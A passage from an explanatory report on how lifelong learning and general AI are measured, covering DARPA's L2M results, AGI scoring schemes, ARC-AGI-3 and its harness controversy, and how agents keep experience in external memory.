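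Teledyne's system learned to recognise emergency vehicles in one task and traffic equipment, such as stop signs, in another. It adjusts how much it learns according to how uncertain it is, an idea based on chemical signals in the brain. It met all five thresholds. Removing the component that consolidated its memories raised maintenance from 0.56 to 1.68 but lowered forward transfer from 11.69 to 10.47. This is the best-known trade-off in the field, between stability (keeping what you know) and plasticity (being able to change).

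HRL trained its system, STELLAR (Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning Architecture), with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The system drove a simulated car or motorcycle through traffic, sometimes in the correct lane and sometimes in the opposite one. HRL ran 33 simulated lifetimes in which each task came up once, in a long block, and 30 in which the same practice came up in shorter, shuffled blocks.

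STELLAR scored lower relative to the experts when the blocks were shuffled, at 1.85 instead of 2.49. The team suspected that it was protecting half-learned skills, which interfered with further learning when the task returned, so they cut the strength of one of its protection mechanisms to a tenth. In matched runs, maintenance rose from −2.73 to 0.26 and relative performance from 1.57 to 2.07, but sample efficiency fell from 7.07 to 3.23. Too much protection can apparently increase forgetting. STELLAR combines 11 components, and this experiment changed only one setting, so it is still unclear how much the other components contribute.

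Argonne National Laboratory based its system on the brains of insects and other small animals. The system had to find targets, get around obstacles and forage while avoiding hazards. The team also tried it in Roundworld, a simpler environment with similar tasks, where it easily met all five thresholds and scored 15 for maintenance. In the more complex world, its maintenance score was −4, with a standard deviation of 11 between lifetimes, so you can learn almost nothing from a single run.

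SRI International's system played short StarCraft II games in which it fought two different sets of enemies or collected minerals. It had a "sleep phase" to consolidate what it had learned. An earlier version slept on a fixed schedule and scored −5.68 for maintenance. When the team had it sleep whenever it detected a change in the game, the score improved to −0.53, although both estimates were noisy.

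Baker and colleagues report that the systems met 52 of 90 thresholds across 18 configurations, though a caption in the same paper gives 45 of 85. Both figures are a little over half. Thirteen configurations met the threshold for forward transfer, but only three met the one for maintenance. DARPA had wanted machines that learn "without forgetting previous learning", and the systems performed worst on this.

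The threshold is very strict, however. Baker and colleagues chose perfection as their standard, and they admit that this can penalise a system too heavily. Any forgetting counts as a failure, so a person who learned five languages and got slightly rusty in one would fail. STELLAR's −0.24 falls below the threshold just as Pennsylvania's −60.1 does, even though STELLAR had forgotten very little.

### Is there a metric?

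Siegelmann's claim had some basis, since by 2017 researchers had proposed ways to score forward and backward transfer in image classifiers. But working groups developed L2M's own scores during the programme, and the test team found early on that no single metric would be enough. In 2023 Baker and colleagues wrote that the field still had no universally accepted metrics.

The definition also changed. The test team replaced Siegelmann's five capabilities with three conditions: a system must learn continuously, transfer and adapt its skills, and keep learning for an arbitrarily long time with limited resources. Choosing what to perceive and staying safe were no longer separate conditions, and none of the five scores measures them. Such a change is reasonable in research, but it suggests that lifelong learning wasn't yet "very well defined" in 2018.

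A bigger problem is that most of the scores measure change rather than ability. A system with frozen weights, which never learns anything, would get exactly 0 for maintenance and 1 for both kinds of transfer because its test scores never change. That would just meet three of the five thresholds. Only the comparison with experts would show that the system hadn't learned. Pennsylvania's fast classifier similarly scored exactly 1.00 for forward transfer in every run, because nothing changed until it saw data for the new task. Baker and colleagues recommend adding a simple test in each environment to check whether the system has learned the task at all.

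Large transfer scores can mislead too. A system that goes from 1 to 12 out of 100 on an unpractised task has a forward transfer ratio of 12, while one that goes from 50 to 100 has a ratio of only 2. The first system also scores higher on the contrast formula, 0.85 to 0.33, though most people would rather have the second. Teledyne's 11.69 is a real gain over its own starting point, but it doesn't mean the system transfers skills eight times as well as SRI's.

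Scores also depend on the choice and order of tasks. SRI's team pointed out that four of its six task variants involved combat, so it expected high forward transfer even from a system not designed for lifelong learning. Order matters because tennis may help with badminton more than the reverse. SRI's final system beat the single-task experts when it learned its tasks in long blocks, with a score of 1.17, but lost to them when the tasks alternated, with 0.91. New and colleagues warn that people should always report scores with the scenario that produced them, to prevent gaming and unfair comparisons.

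This is very close to the problem that Majumdar found with general AI. SRI's system and its experts swapped ranks when the timetable changed, much as the two systems in the office example did when the mix of work changed.

The L2M researchers, by contrast, filled in the missing details. Their evaluation protocol specifies the tasks, their schedule, any prior training and the number of lifetimes, so another laboratory could repeat the test and get a different answer. The claim that STELLAR outperforms single-task experts on a certain set of driving tasks is either true or false, though it doesn't show how well the system would handle driving in general. Siegelmann was therefore right that lifelong learning is easier to define than general AI, but wrong if she meant that it can be measured like distance, on a single scale that shows how far there is left to go.

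The programme also left out some things that the word "lifelong" implies. Because of limits on computing power, a lifetime might contain only three repetitions of four main tasks. The test team chose not to measure how much computing power each system used, although its own definition includes limited resources. It also had to drop a sixth score, meant to show whether systems recovered faster from setbacks as they gained experience, partly because some systems never recovered enough to measure.

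The tasks were narrow too. None of them resembles the work of Patel's video editor. The same formulas could in principle cover such a job, if someone could score the editing and afford to run the test many times. (Researchers have since built other tests for agents based on language models.)

### How close was "a close time"?

L2M produced a shared vocabulary, five scores with free software to calculate them, and several systems that learned a few tasks in simulation with less forgetting than before. Outside simulation, it produced some striking robots, such as the limb that learned to walk. These are respectable results for a research programme, but they fall short of the cars Siegelmann had asked for, which would improve with every snowy drive. HRL tested a car in a driving simulator.

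She didn't say in Prague how long "a close time" was, but in March 2019 she said that the fixed methods behind AI at the time "will quickly give way to systems capable of learning in the field". More than seven years later, those methods haven't given way. The weights of most language models still stay fixed during use, and Hassabis still lists continual learning among the things AI lacks. A few products, such as Cursor Tab, do learn from their users.

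She may have underestimated how useful a frozen system could become. GPT-3, which appeared in 2020 in the middle of her programme, was impressively good at in-context learning. That didn't solve the problem she had described, but it probably made solving it much less urgent for the companies with the most money.

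## Can general AI be given a test?

The L2M researchers could test lifelong learning because they first specified the tasks, the schedule and the comparison. Several groups have tried to do the same for general AI. Some score a system on a list of human abilities, some want to compare it with a large sample of people, and some measure how efficiently it learns new skills. These groups treat learning very differently, so they can reach different verdicts on the same model.

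### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Gary Marcus. They signed the same definition even though they disagree about a great deal.

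Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence. Psychologists built this theory by giving people many kinds of mental test and working out which scores tend to rise and fall together. The list has ten abilities worth ten points each, and a total of 100% means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills, and they don't claim that the score predicts which jobs AI could take over.

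| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's total, but both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, which the paper describes as the ability to "continually learn new information". The sample questions are easy for people. For example, a user might ask for the name of someone the system met yesterday, or for a summary of the ending of a draft novel from the day before. Of the ten points for long-term memory storage, four are for linking pieces of information, three for remembering the gist of stories and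 events, and three for exact recall.

Most of these questions test whether the system has kept a piece of information, which is only part of lifelong learning. In the question closest to testing a skill, the system must format a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. An assistant could earn all ten points without ever becoming a better video editor. GPT-5 also missed the one other point for learning, in the reasoning section, which is for working out a hidden card-sorting rule from feedback on each attempt.

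Hendrycks and colleagues don't accept a long context window as a substitute for storage. They call it a "contortion" when people load a whole codebase into the window to make up for missing memory, because this is expensive and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. (Whether notes and files outside the model should earn credit is a dispute of its own.)

The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues gives total scores only for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since. In early 2026 Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 would do better when run inside agent software, especially on memory, but he highly doubted that it would reach 100%. He also suspected that even 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to benchmark.

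### Is a missing memory worth only ten points?

A system with perfect scores for nine abilities and zero for memory storage would total 90%, which looks very close to AGI, although the system couldn't remember anything from yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this case themselves, describe it as a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. They also compare the mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, which is a good reason not to add up the scores.

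Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights, which give the same score to a system with 90% for knowledge and nothing for speed as to one with 90% for speed and nothing for memory. Reynolds thinks the first system is merely slow, while the second lacks part of what makes up general intelligence.

A geometric mean would punish the gap much more. It multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise, based on a family of averages:

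*M*ₚ = (average of *s*ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

Here *s* stands for each of the ten scores. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak abilities lower the result more. The result is the geometric mean at *p* = 0 (which needs a separate formula) and the harmonic mean, which penalizes weak abilities even more, at *p* = −1. Fourati averages the results for every *p* from −1 to 1.

| Way of combining the scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Perfect except for memory |
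|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27% | 58% | 90% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Geometric mean with Fourati's floor | 0% | 16% | 25% |
| Fourati's combined score | 7% | 24% | about 38% |

(Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, a point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues give.)

The floor in the third row greatly affects the score. A single zero would make the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny number, in effect a millionth of full marks. With a thousandth instead, GPT-5 would score about 31% rather than 16%. Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% for memory storage. Its ordinary average would rise by just three points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. He takes gains like this as a sign that modest progress on the weakest ability can bring disproportionate benefits. However, much of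 the increase comes from removing the millionth from the calculation.

As further support, he notes that versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, which is closer to the model's 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different units, and the puzzle makers could have raised the scores by writing easier puzzles.

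The geometric mean also gives absurd results for people. A deaf historian might score zero for auditory processing and therefore zero overall, though nobody would doubt her general intelligence. The ordinary average would give her up to 90%, the same as the machine with amnesia. Both formulas treat a missing sense the same as a missing ability to learn. Somebody has to decide which abilities a general intelligence can do without, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that weighting the abilities equally is only one reasonable choice.

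### Compared with which people?

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult, but a score of 100% on their test represents someone who has mastered everything on their list, and such people must be rare. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind criticize existing tests, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. They propose giving people and machines the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools.

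Their March 2026 framework lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The human sample would be adults who represent the population and have at least finished secondary school. Evaluators would keep the tasks private so that developers couldn't train on them, and an independent party would check both the tasks and the results.

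Under the framework, evaluators would report what percentage of the human sample the system beats on each of the ten faculties. They would not combine these results into an overall score, which avoids having to decide how much each faculty should count. A system below the human median on even one faculty would have a significant weakness, while one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations.

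Few people would score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, and scores that follow a bell curve, only one person in eleven would. Burnell and colleagues write that a system which lags behind humans on any faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence, but if lagging means scoring below the median, most people can't match it either.

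DeepMind's earlier proposal, Levels of AGI, compared systems with people who are skilled at each task and set its "competent" level at that group's median. According to Todd, there is also an "expert" level at the 90th percentile and a top level for systems that beat everybody. The choice of comparison group greatly changes the result. The median adult can't translate Portuguese into Japanese, so a poor translation program beats most adults but loses to nearly every translator. Todd prefers the skilled group because employers don't hire people at random. A random sample makes more sense for basic faculties such as attention, which everyone uses.

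Learning is much more prominent in the 2026 framework than in the ten-point lists. Burnell and colleagues name six kinds: forming concepts, linking things that occur together, learning from reward and punishment, learning by watching others, learning through practice, and learning language. They add in a footnote that a robust system should also retain new skills over time. They distinguish failing to learn something from forgetting it, which they treat as a failure of memory.

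But they can't yet test most of this. They report large gaps in existing tests of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so developers may have trained their models on them. DeepMind is working with academics on new ones. The profiles in the paper are of imaginary systems, so the framework can't yet show how close a real model is to general AI.

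### Learning a game without the rules

Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, thinks all such lists measure the wrong thing. In 2019 he proposed that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills, and that performance at any particular task is a poor measure of it (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). A program can become superhuman at Go by playing far more games than any person could, so its skill reflects how much it practiced rather than how well it learns. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, therefore defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. LeCun and his co-authors want to measure nearly the same thing, though they wouldn't call it AGI.

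ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games invented for the test. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games rely only on ideas that people pick up very early in life, such as that objects persist, things fall and some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps 110 of the games private.

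The score depends on how many moves a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the AI takes *a* moves, the AI gets (*h*/*a*)² of the credit for that level. If people need 10 moves, an AI that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. An AI that beats the baseline can earn slightly more than full credit. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15.

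If an AI matches people on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many moves as they do on level 3, and gets stuck on level 4, it finishes three of the five levels but scores only (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 25%.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it kept a game if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished, so a typical person may not solve them all. The baseline for each level also leaves out anyone who failed to complete that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI has a stake in making the human score look low, but you would expect an estimate well below 100% from these rules.

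At launch, the best model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains how two slightly later models failed. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves without learning how the game worked. Its reasoning incorrectly assumed that a click teleported its character, but the level could be finished despite this mistake. The second level required the real rule, which involved pushing and matching shapes, and the model never recovered.

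The analysis uses the term "continual learning" for carrying a lesson from one level to the next. This is real learning, but it only has to last for one game, and a player who works out the rules can finish most of the games in a few minutes each. A model with frozen weights can therefore do very well on ARC-AGI-3 through in-context learning. Patel's complaint was about what happens after the session ends, which this test doesn't measure.

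Some features of the scoring also favour machines, and others favour people. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the score charges for moves but not for thinking, so a program could spend an hour on each move without penalty. The same paper argues that perception matters more than planning for the scores. Models receive each picture as text, while people simply see it. The foundation had already rejected this explanation for the low scores, because a hand-built harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game, so the model could evidently read the grid. (On another game the same harness left it at 0%.)

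IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes two risks in testing for general AI. A test-taker can look intelligent by using a shortcut, like Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people around him. It can also look stupid because the procedure is unfamiliar or it has trouble perceiving the questions. OpenAI thought something like this had happened to its model.

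### 62.7% or 99.9%?

In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could finish commercial games such as *Pokémon FireRed*. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise the record when it grew too long. With both changes, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

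ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. With the "Provider Adapter" harness, which preserves the model's reasoning state and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9%. In a run with this second harness, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" in a statement OpenAI published at the launch.

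The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The article also corrects a widespread comparison, repeated in The Next Web's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an enormous gain for one generation of models.

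Which score should count depends on the question. The standard harness treats every company's model the same way, so it is better for comparing models. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human players didn't lose their train of thought after every move. It also fits the advice of Burnell and colleagues to test the whole system that a company sells. In favor of the standard harness, the foundation argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. Astra is impressive by that standard but does not yet meet it.

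Neither score proves that Astra is AGI, and ARC Prize says, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score wouldn't be proof. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and "any skill a human can" acquire includes much more than small puzzle games. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

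A high score could also partly reflect practice, which Chollet wanted to exclude. *ARC-AGI-3* reports signs that developers' training data had included earlier ARC puzzles. Gemini 3, for example, used the puzzles' number code for colours although it wasn't in the prompt. The foundation deliberately made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones, which helps, but it warned that a company could still train on large numbers of similar games. Outsiders can't easily rule this out for Astra or any other closed model.

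### One model, many verdicts

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. It said, "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." Its list starts with the Turing test and includes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which is usually described as requiring a machine to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee.

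It also includes the ten tasks from Marcus and Brundage, of which a system has to complete eight. This rule is another way to combine scores, and it allows any two failures, however bad. A system could therefore pass without mastering a new video game, the known task closest to learning on the job. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it might do well on that task, although a grid puzzle is much simpler than a commercial game. Human judges would have to assess the Oscar-calibre screenplay, and they may disagree.

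*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, claims that general AI already exists, but by a much lower standard. It defines a "competent AGI" as one that works within a specific domain, under close supervision, and can identify gaps in its knowledge but not reliably fill them. That is close to what most people mean by narrow AI, and DeepMind's scale requires much more for an AI to count as "competent".

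| Test | Standard | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Passes for a person in conversation | Earlier GPT models provide evidence for a pass |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learns new games as efficiently as people | 99.9% or 62.7%, depending on the harness |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most valuable work | Not shown |
| Marcus–Brundage | Completes eight of ten very different tasks | Undecided |
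| Coffee test | Makes coffee in an unfamiliar house | Can't try without a robot |
| Forrester's first stage | Works in one domain under close supervision | Pass |

The AGI Society also warns against adding up what different systems can do. A company's systems may together be able to do nearly everything without any one of them being general. Within days of the AGI claims, for example, OpenAI presented a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

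In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) carried out a similar exercise, examining the claim that the systems of 2024 and 2025 are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. It failed under the ten-ability profile, DeepMind's levels and Chollet's efficiency measure, and it couldn't be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and Aguilera Briones asks others to repeat the exercise. But the basic conclusion, that the definitions measure different quantities, is hard to dispute.

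More capable models won't remove this disagreement unless one of them passes everything. Because of Astra, Chollet's measure now gives a far more favourable result than it did in 2025, but the foundation responded that its next test should cover things like open-ended innovation. This is consistent with its view, which it has always held, that the gap between AI and people is a moving target. It also means that no ARC test can ever show that AGI has arrived.

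### What people would have to agree on

A good start for an agreement is Majumdar's list of missing details: the tasks, how often each comes up, the scoring, and the time and tools allowed. The tests above show that people would also have to choose whom to compare the system with, and whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. None of these choices is neutral, but people can make them openly and stick to them, as doctors do when they set a threshold for high blood pressure.

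They would also have to agree on who decides. Aguilera Briones wants every definition to record who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies the result and who may change the rules. ARC-AGI-3 shows why this matters. The foundation had planned to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard. Then OpenAI, which stood to benefit, argued that the test was handicapping its model, and by September the foundation was reporting a second, much higher score. OpenAI's argument was good, and the foundation labels both results clearly. But if OpenAI had controlled the leaderboard, outsiders would have had little reason to trust the change.

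For lifelong learning, anyone designing a test would also need to decide how long a skill has to last. The questions in the ten-ability profile cover material from a few days earlier at most, ARC-AGI-3 tests learning only within a single game, and DeepMind's framework includes learning but has few tests for it. A better test would give a system an unfamiliar job, let it practise for weeks, then check whether it had improved and could still do its old work. The L2M scores could be used to measure this, along with a simple measure of how well the system does the job.

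Such a test would be slow. Patel wants to know whether an AI video editor will understand his audience after six months, and testing that directly would take six months. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 99.9% in less time than that, so the company would probably have replaced the model before the result came in.

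## Does memory outside the model count as learning?

When a company replaces its model, it loses anything the old model learned on the job and stored in its weights, but the new model can read the old one's notes. Some people therefore expect AI to learn on the job mainly by keeping better notes. Others think that a system with frozen weights hasn't learned anything, however good its notes are.

### One correction, four ways to keep it

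Suppose the veterinary clinic's assistant tells an owner that cleaning her dog's teeth will cost $200. A vet tells it never to quote a price for dental work before an examination, because the dog may need teeth pulled, which can double the bill. The model's weights won't change, so the correction will last only if it is saved as text.

At first, new information stays in the context window word for word and can affect everything the model writes until the session ends. But it may lose its effect sooner. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) cites evidence that models can get much worse at using information in the window as the window fills up, even when everything still fits.

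If the session runs long, the software has the model summarise it, clears the window and puts the summary at the top. The summary might include the rule "don't quote prices for dental work" but not the reason for it, which is the problem Patel had with Claude Code. The next owner asks what it costs to remove a lump. Someone who remembered the reason would realise nobody can price the removal without seeing the lump, but a model that has only the rule may well name a figure.

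The third way is a file of notes. Before the session ends, the model writes a few short points, which the software loads at the start of every later session, and some longer documents, which the model can open when needed. The correction can now last for months. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay in favour of this method, explains that models have been bad at it because they have to work out what information a fresh copy would lack and guess how that copy will respond to the note. The essay also finds that one model, Kimi K2.5, keeps bringing up notes unrelated to the conversation.

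When the notes become too numerous to load, the software can keep them in a searchable store. When a message arrives, a search program looks for notes with a similar meaning and copies the best few matches into the window. A question about dental prices will probably bring up the vet's correction, but a question about a lump may not. As the store grows, other notes can also push the correction out of the top matches, so the system in effect forgets it even though it is still in the store.

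So the system must keep the correction, find it, apply it properly and do the job better as a result. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that many memory tests only check whether a system can answer questions about its past. The assistant could pass such a test by reciting the clinic's rule on dental prices perfectly, and still quote the wrong price for the lump.

### A workaround or a way of learning?

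Hendrycks and colleagues call retrieval a "contortion", as they do the use of long contexts in place of memory. They think retrieval hides that the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training and has no lasting memory of its own experience. They accept that a search tool reduces the errors caused by unreliable recall, but not that looking up facts in a database can replace lasting memory. They also warn that people who mistake workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

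As a possible remedy, they suggest a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers attach to a model and can keep training. But an adapter is also an add-on, so their objection can't just be that the memory sits outside the original model. They seem to want experience to change how the system responds without the system having to look anything up.

Burnell and colleagues care only about what a system accomplishes, and they deliberately take no position on how it stores its memories. They do recognize that tools can spoil a test. If a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test only measures how well it searches. The clinic's notes seem different, because they record the system's own experience and nobody could find them online.

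They also mention that in people, learning a skill can be separate from learning facts. People with severe amnesia can get better at a manual skill without remembering that they ever practised it. An assistant with notes could have the opposite problem, keeping a perfect record of every correction without improving its judgement. Patel's saxophone student would have the same problem.

But some skills can be written down. An agent that works out how to convert a supplier's messy price list can save the program it wrote and run it again next month. Voyager, an agent that plays *Minecraft*, builds a library of such programs and checks that each one works before adding it. Voyager can now do things it couldn't do before, so it would be odd to say that it had only memorised facts.

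*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which presents a test for agents, has a definition that covers both kinds of learning:

(*θ*′, *s*′) = *U*(*θ*, *s*, *e*)

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *s* for everything the harness keeps outside them, and *e* for new experience. *U* is the procedure that turns these into new weights *θ*′ and new stored material *s*′. With frozen weights, *θ*′ equals *θ* and only *s* changes. Either change counts as learning if it is meant to improve later work while preserving useful old abilities. This definition seems the most practical because it leaves experiments to settle whether notes can achieve both aims.

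### Fitting a year into a window

Suppose an office assistant reads and writes 20,000 tokens an hour and works 2,000 hours a year, for a total of 40 million tokens. A context window of one million tokens would fill after 50 hours, a little over a working week.

A year's work, at 40 million tokens, takes up only about 160 megabytes as text, but holding it all in context would take 12.8 terabytes of memory at the 320 kilobytes per token that Patel calculated for Llama 3 70B. That is about 90 times as much as the model's weights take up at two bytes each.

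The assistant therefore has to condense its experience. *Prosaic Continual Learning* assumes a window of one million tokens, with half reserved for the current task, and ten tasks a day that each add 1,000 tokens of notes. The notes then fill the other half in 50 days. The author expects that by then a new model will arrive and rewrite the notes more briefly. The author considers 10,000 tokens a day close to a worst case, and at 1,000 a day the space would last 500 days. But the office assistant gets through 160,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so at 1,000 tokens of notes a day it could keep only one token in 160.

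Whether that is enough depends on how much of the job follows rules. Suppose the clinic has *n* unrelated yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and will accept errors on a share *δ* of them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* gives the minimum storage as *n*[1 − *h*(*δ*)] bits, where *h*(*δ*) = −*δ* log₂ *δ* − (1 − *δ*) log₂(1 − *δ*). For 1,000 facts and 10% errors, that is 531 bits, and twice as many facts would need twice the storage. A rule can save a great deal of space, because one line about examining the animal first replaces hundreds of separate cases. The same limit applies to facts stored in the model's weights, so it doesn't favour either weights or outside memory.

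The essay's author is fairly confident that notes and long contexts can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, and expects them to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. The author admits that the model gets no more intelligent until the next version. To improve the notes, the author suggests giving them to a fresh copy of the model and testing it on similar and different tasks. The model that wrote the notes would be rewarded based on the copy's results, with a small penalty for the notes' length. This sounds feasible, but the author hasn't tried it.

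### Do agents get better with experience?

Early tests of lifelong learning gave agents sequences of related tasks. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025) tests whether agents can pick up basic skills, transfer them to other tasks and stay reliable over a long series of tasks that depend on each other. The benchmark has 1,396 samples, according to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025).

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, object that *LifelongAgentBench* builds its tasks around skills named in advance, such as particular database commands. They wanted agents to discover something they hadn't been told and couldn't have learned in training. In one of their six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure table and column names. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores better the fewer it needs.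 Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables and change some of the formats, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

They also run the same system with its memory wiped before every question. If it averages 40 out of 100 that way and 55 with its memory, the memory has added 15 of the 60 missing points, a gain of 25%. This comparison separates learning from ability the model already had, which most of the L2M scores didn't do.

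| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which condenses long sessions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Retrieval from a store (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
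| "Playbook" of lessons (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

All of these gains are above zero, so systems with frozen weights do improve with experience. But even the best closed only about a quarter of the gap. Agents often kept early beliefs that feedback had shown to be wrong. A stronger model didn't necessarily learn more. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% with its whole history in context, less than Sonnet 4.6.

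Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything works better than dedicated memory systems. Keeping the full history did beat the playbook with every model, and it beat the notepad with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more with a notepad (9.4%) than with its full history (6.2%), and with GPT-5.4, retrieval gained as much as the full history. Their sequences are also short, with tens of problems each, which makes it easier to keep everything. That would no longer be possible after a year of office work. They didn't test methods that change the weights, so the results can't show whether those would do better.

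*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is closer to ordinary work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks for 89 job roles. Each task is a series of five assignments, and an agent has to pass each one before it can attempt the next. In one task, the agent starts by working out which bug fixes a company's old processor design lacks. Later it has to adapt a fix, test the result and write a notice for customers, using what it found earlier. The agents' weights stay frozen, but the agents keep their notes from one task to the next.

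The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the ladders. These low figures don't directly measure learning. An agent that passed three-quarters of the levels it reached, and never got better or worse, would score almost the same, with about 46% of levels passed and 24% of ladders finished. Later levels are meant to be harder, so an agent with a steady pass rate could even be learning. The marking is also strict, because an agent fails a level if it misses any one of roughly 27 criteria. An agent with a 97% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would pass only 44% of levels.

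When agents received feedback after a failure and could revise their work once, the median system's score rose by 5.3 points. This shows that they can use feedback, but a second attempt would probably have helped somewhat even without it.

Memory can also make a system worse. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes an experiment in which a fairly small open model used the retrieval system Mem0. The researchers tested the model on the same 50 questions at intervals and compared its scores with those of a copy whose memory they had reset. After 64 training conversations, the model with memory scored 7.1 points higher than the copy. It scored 10.4 points lower after 128 conversations and 13.9 points lower after 256. In results pooled with a second set of runs, the early gain shrank to 3.2 points, but the later losses remained.

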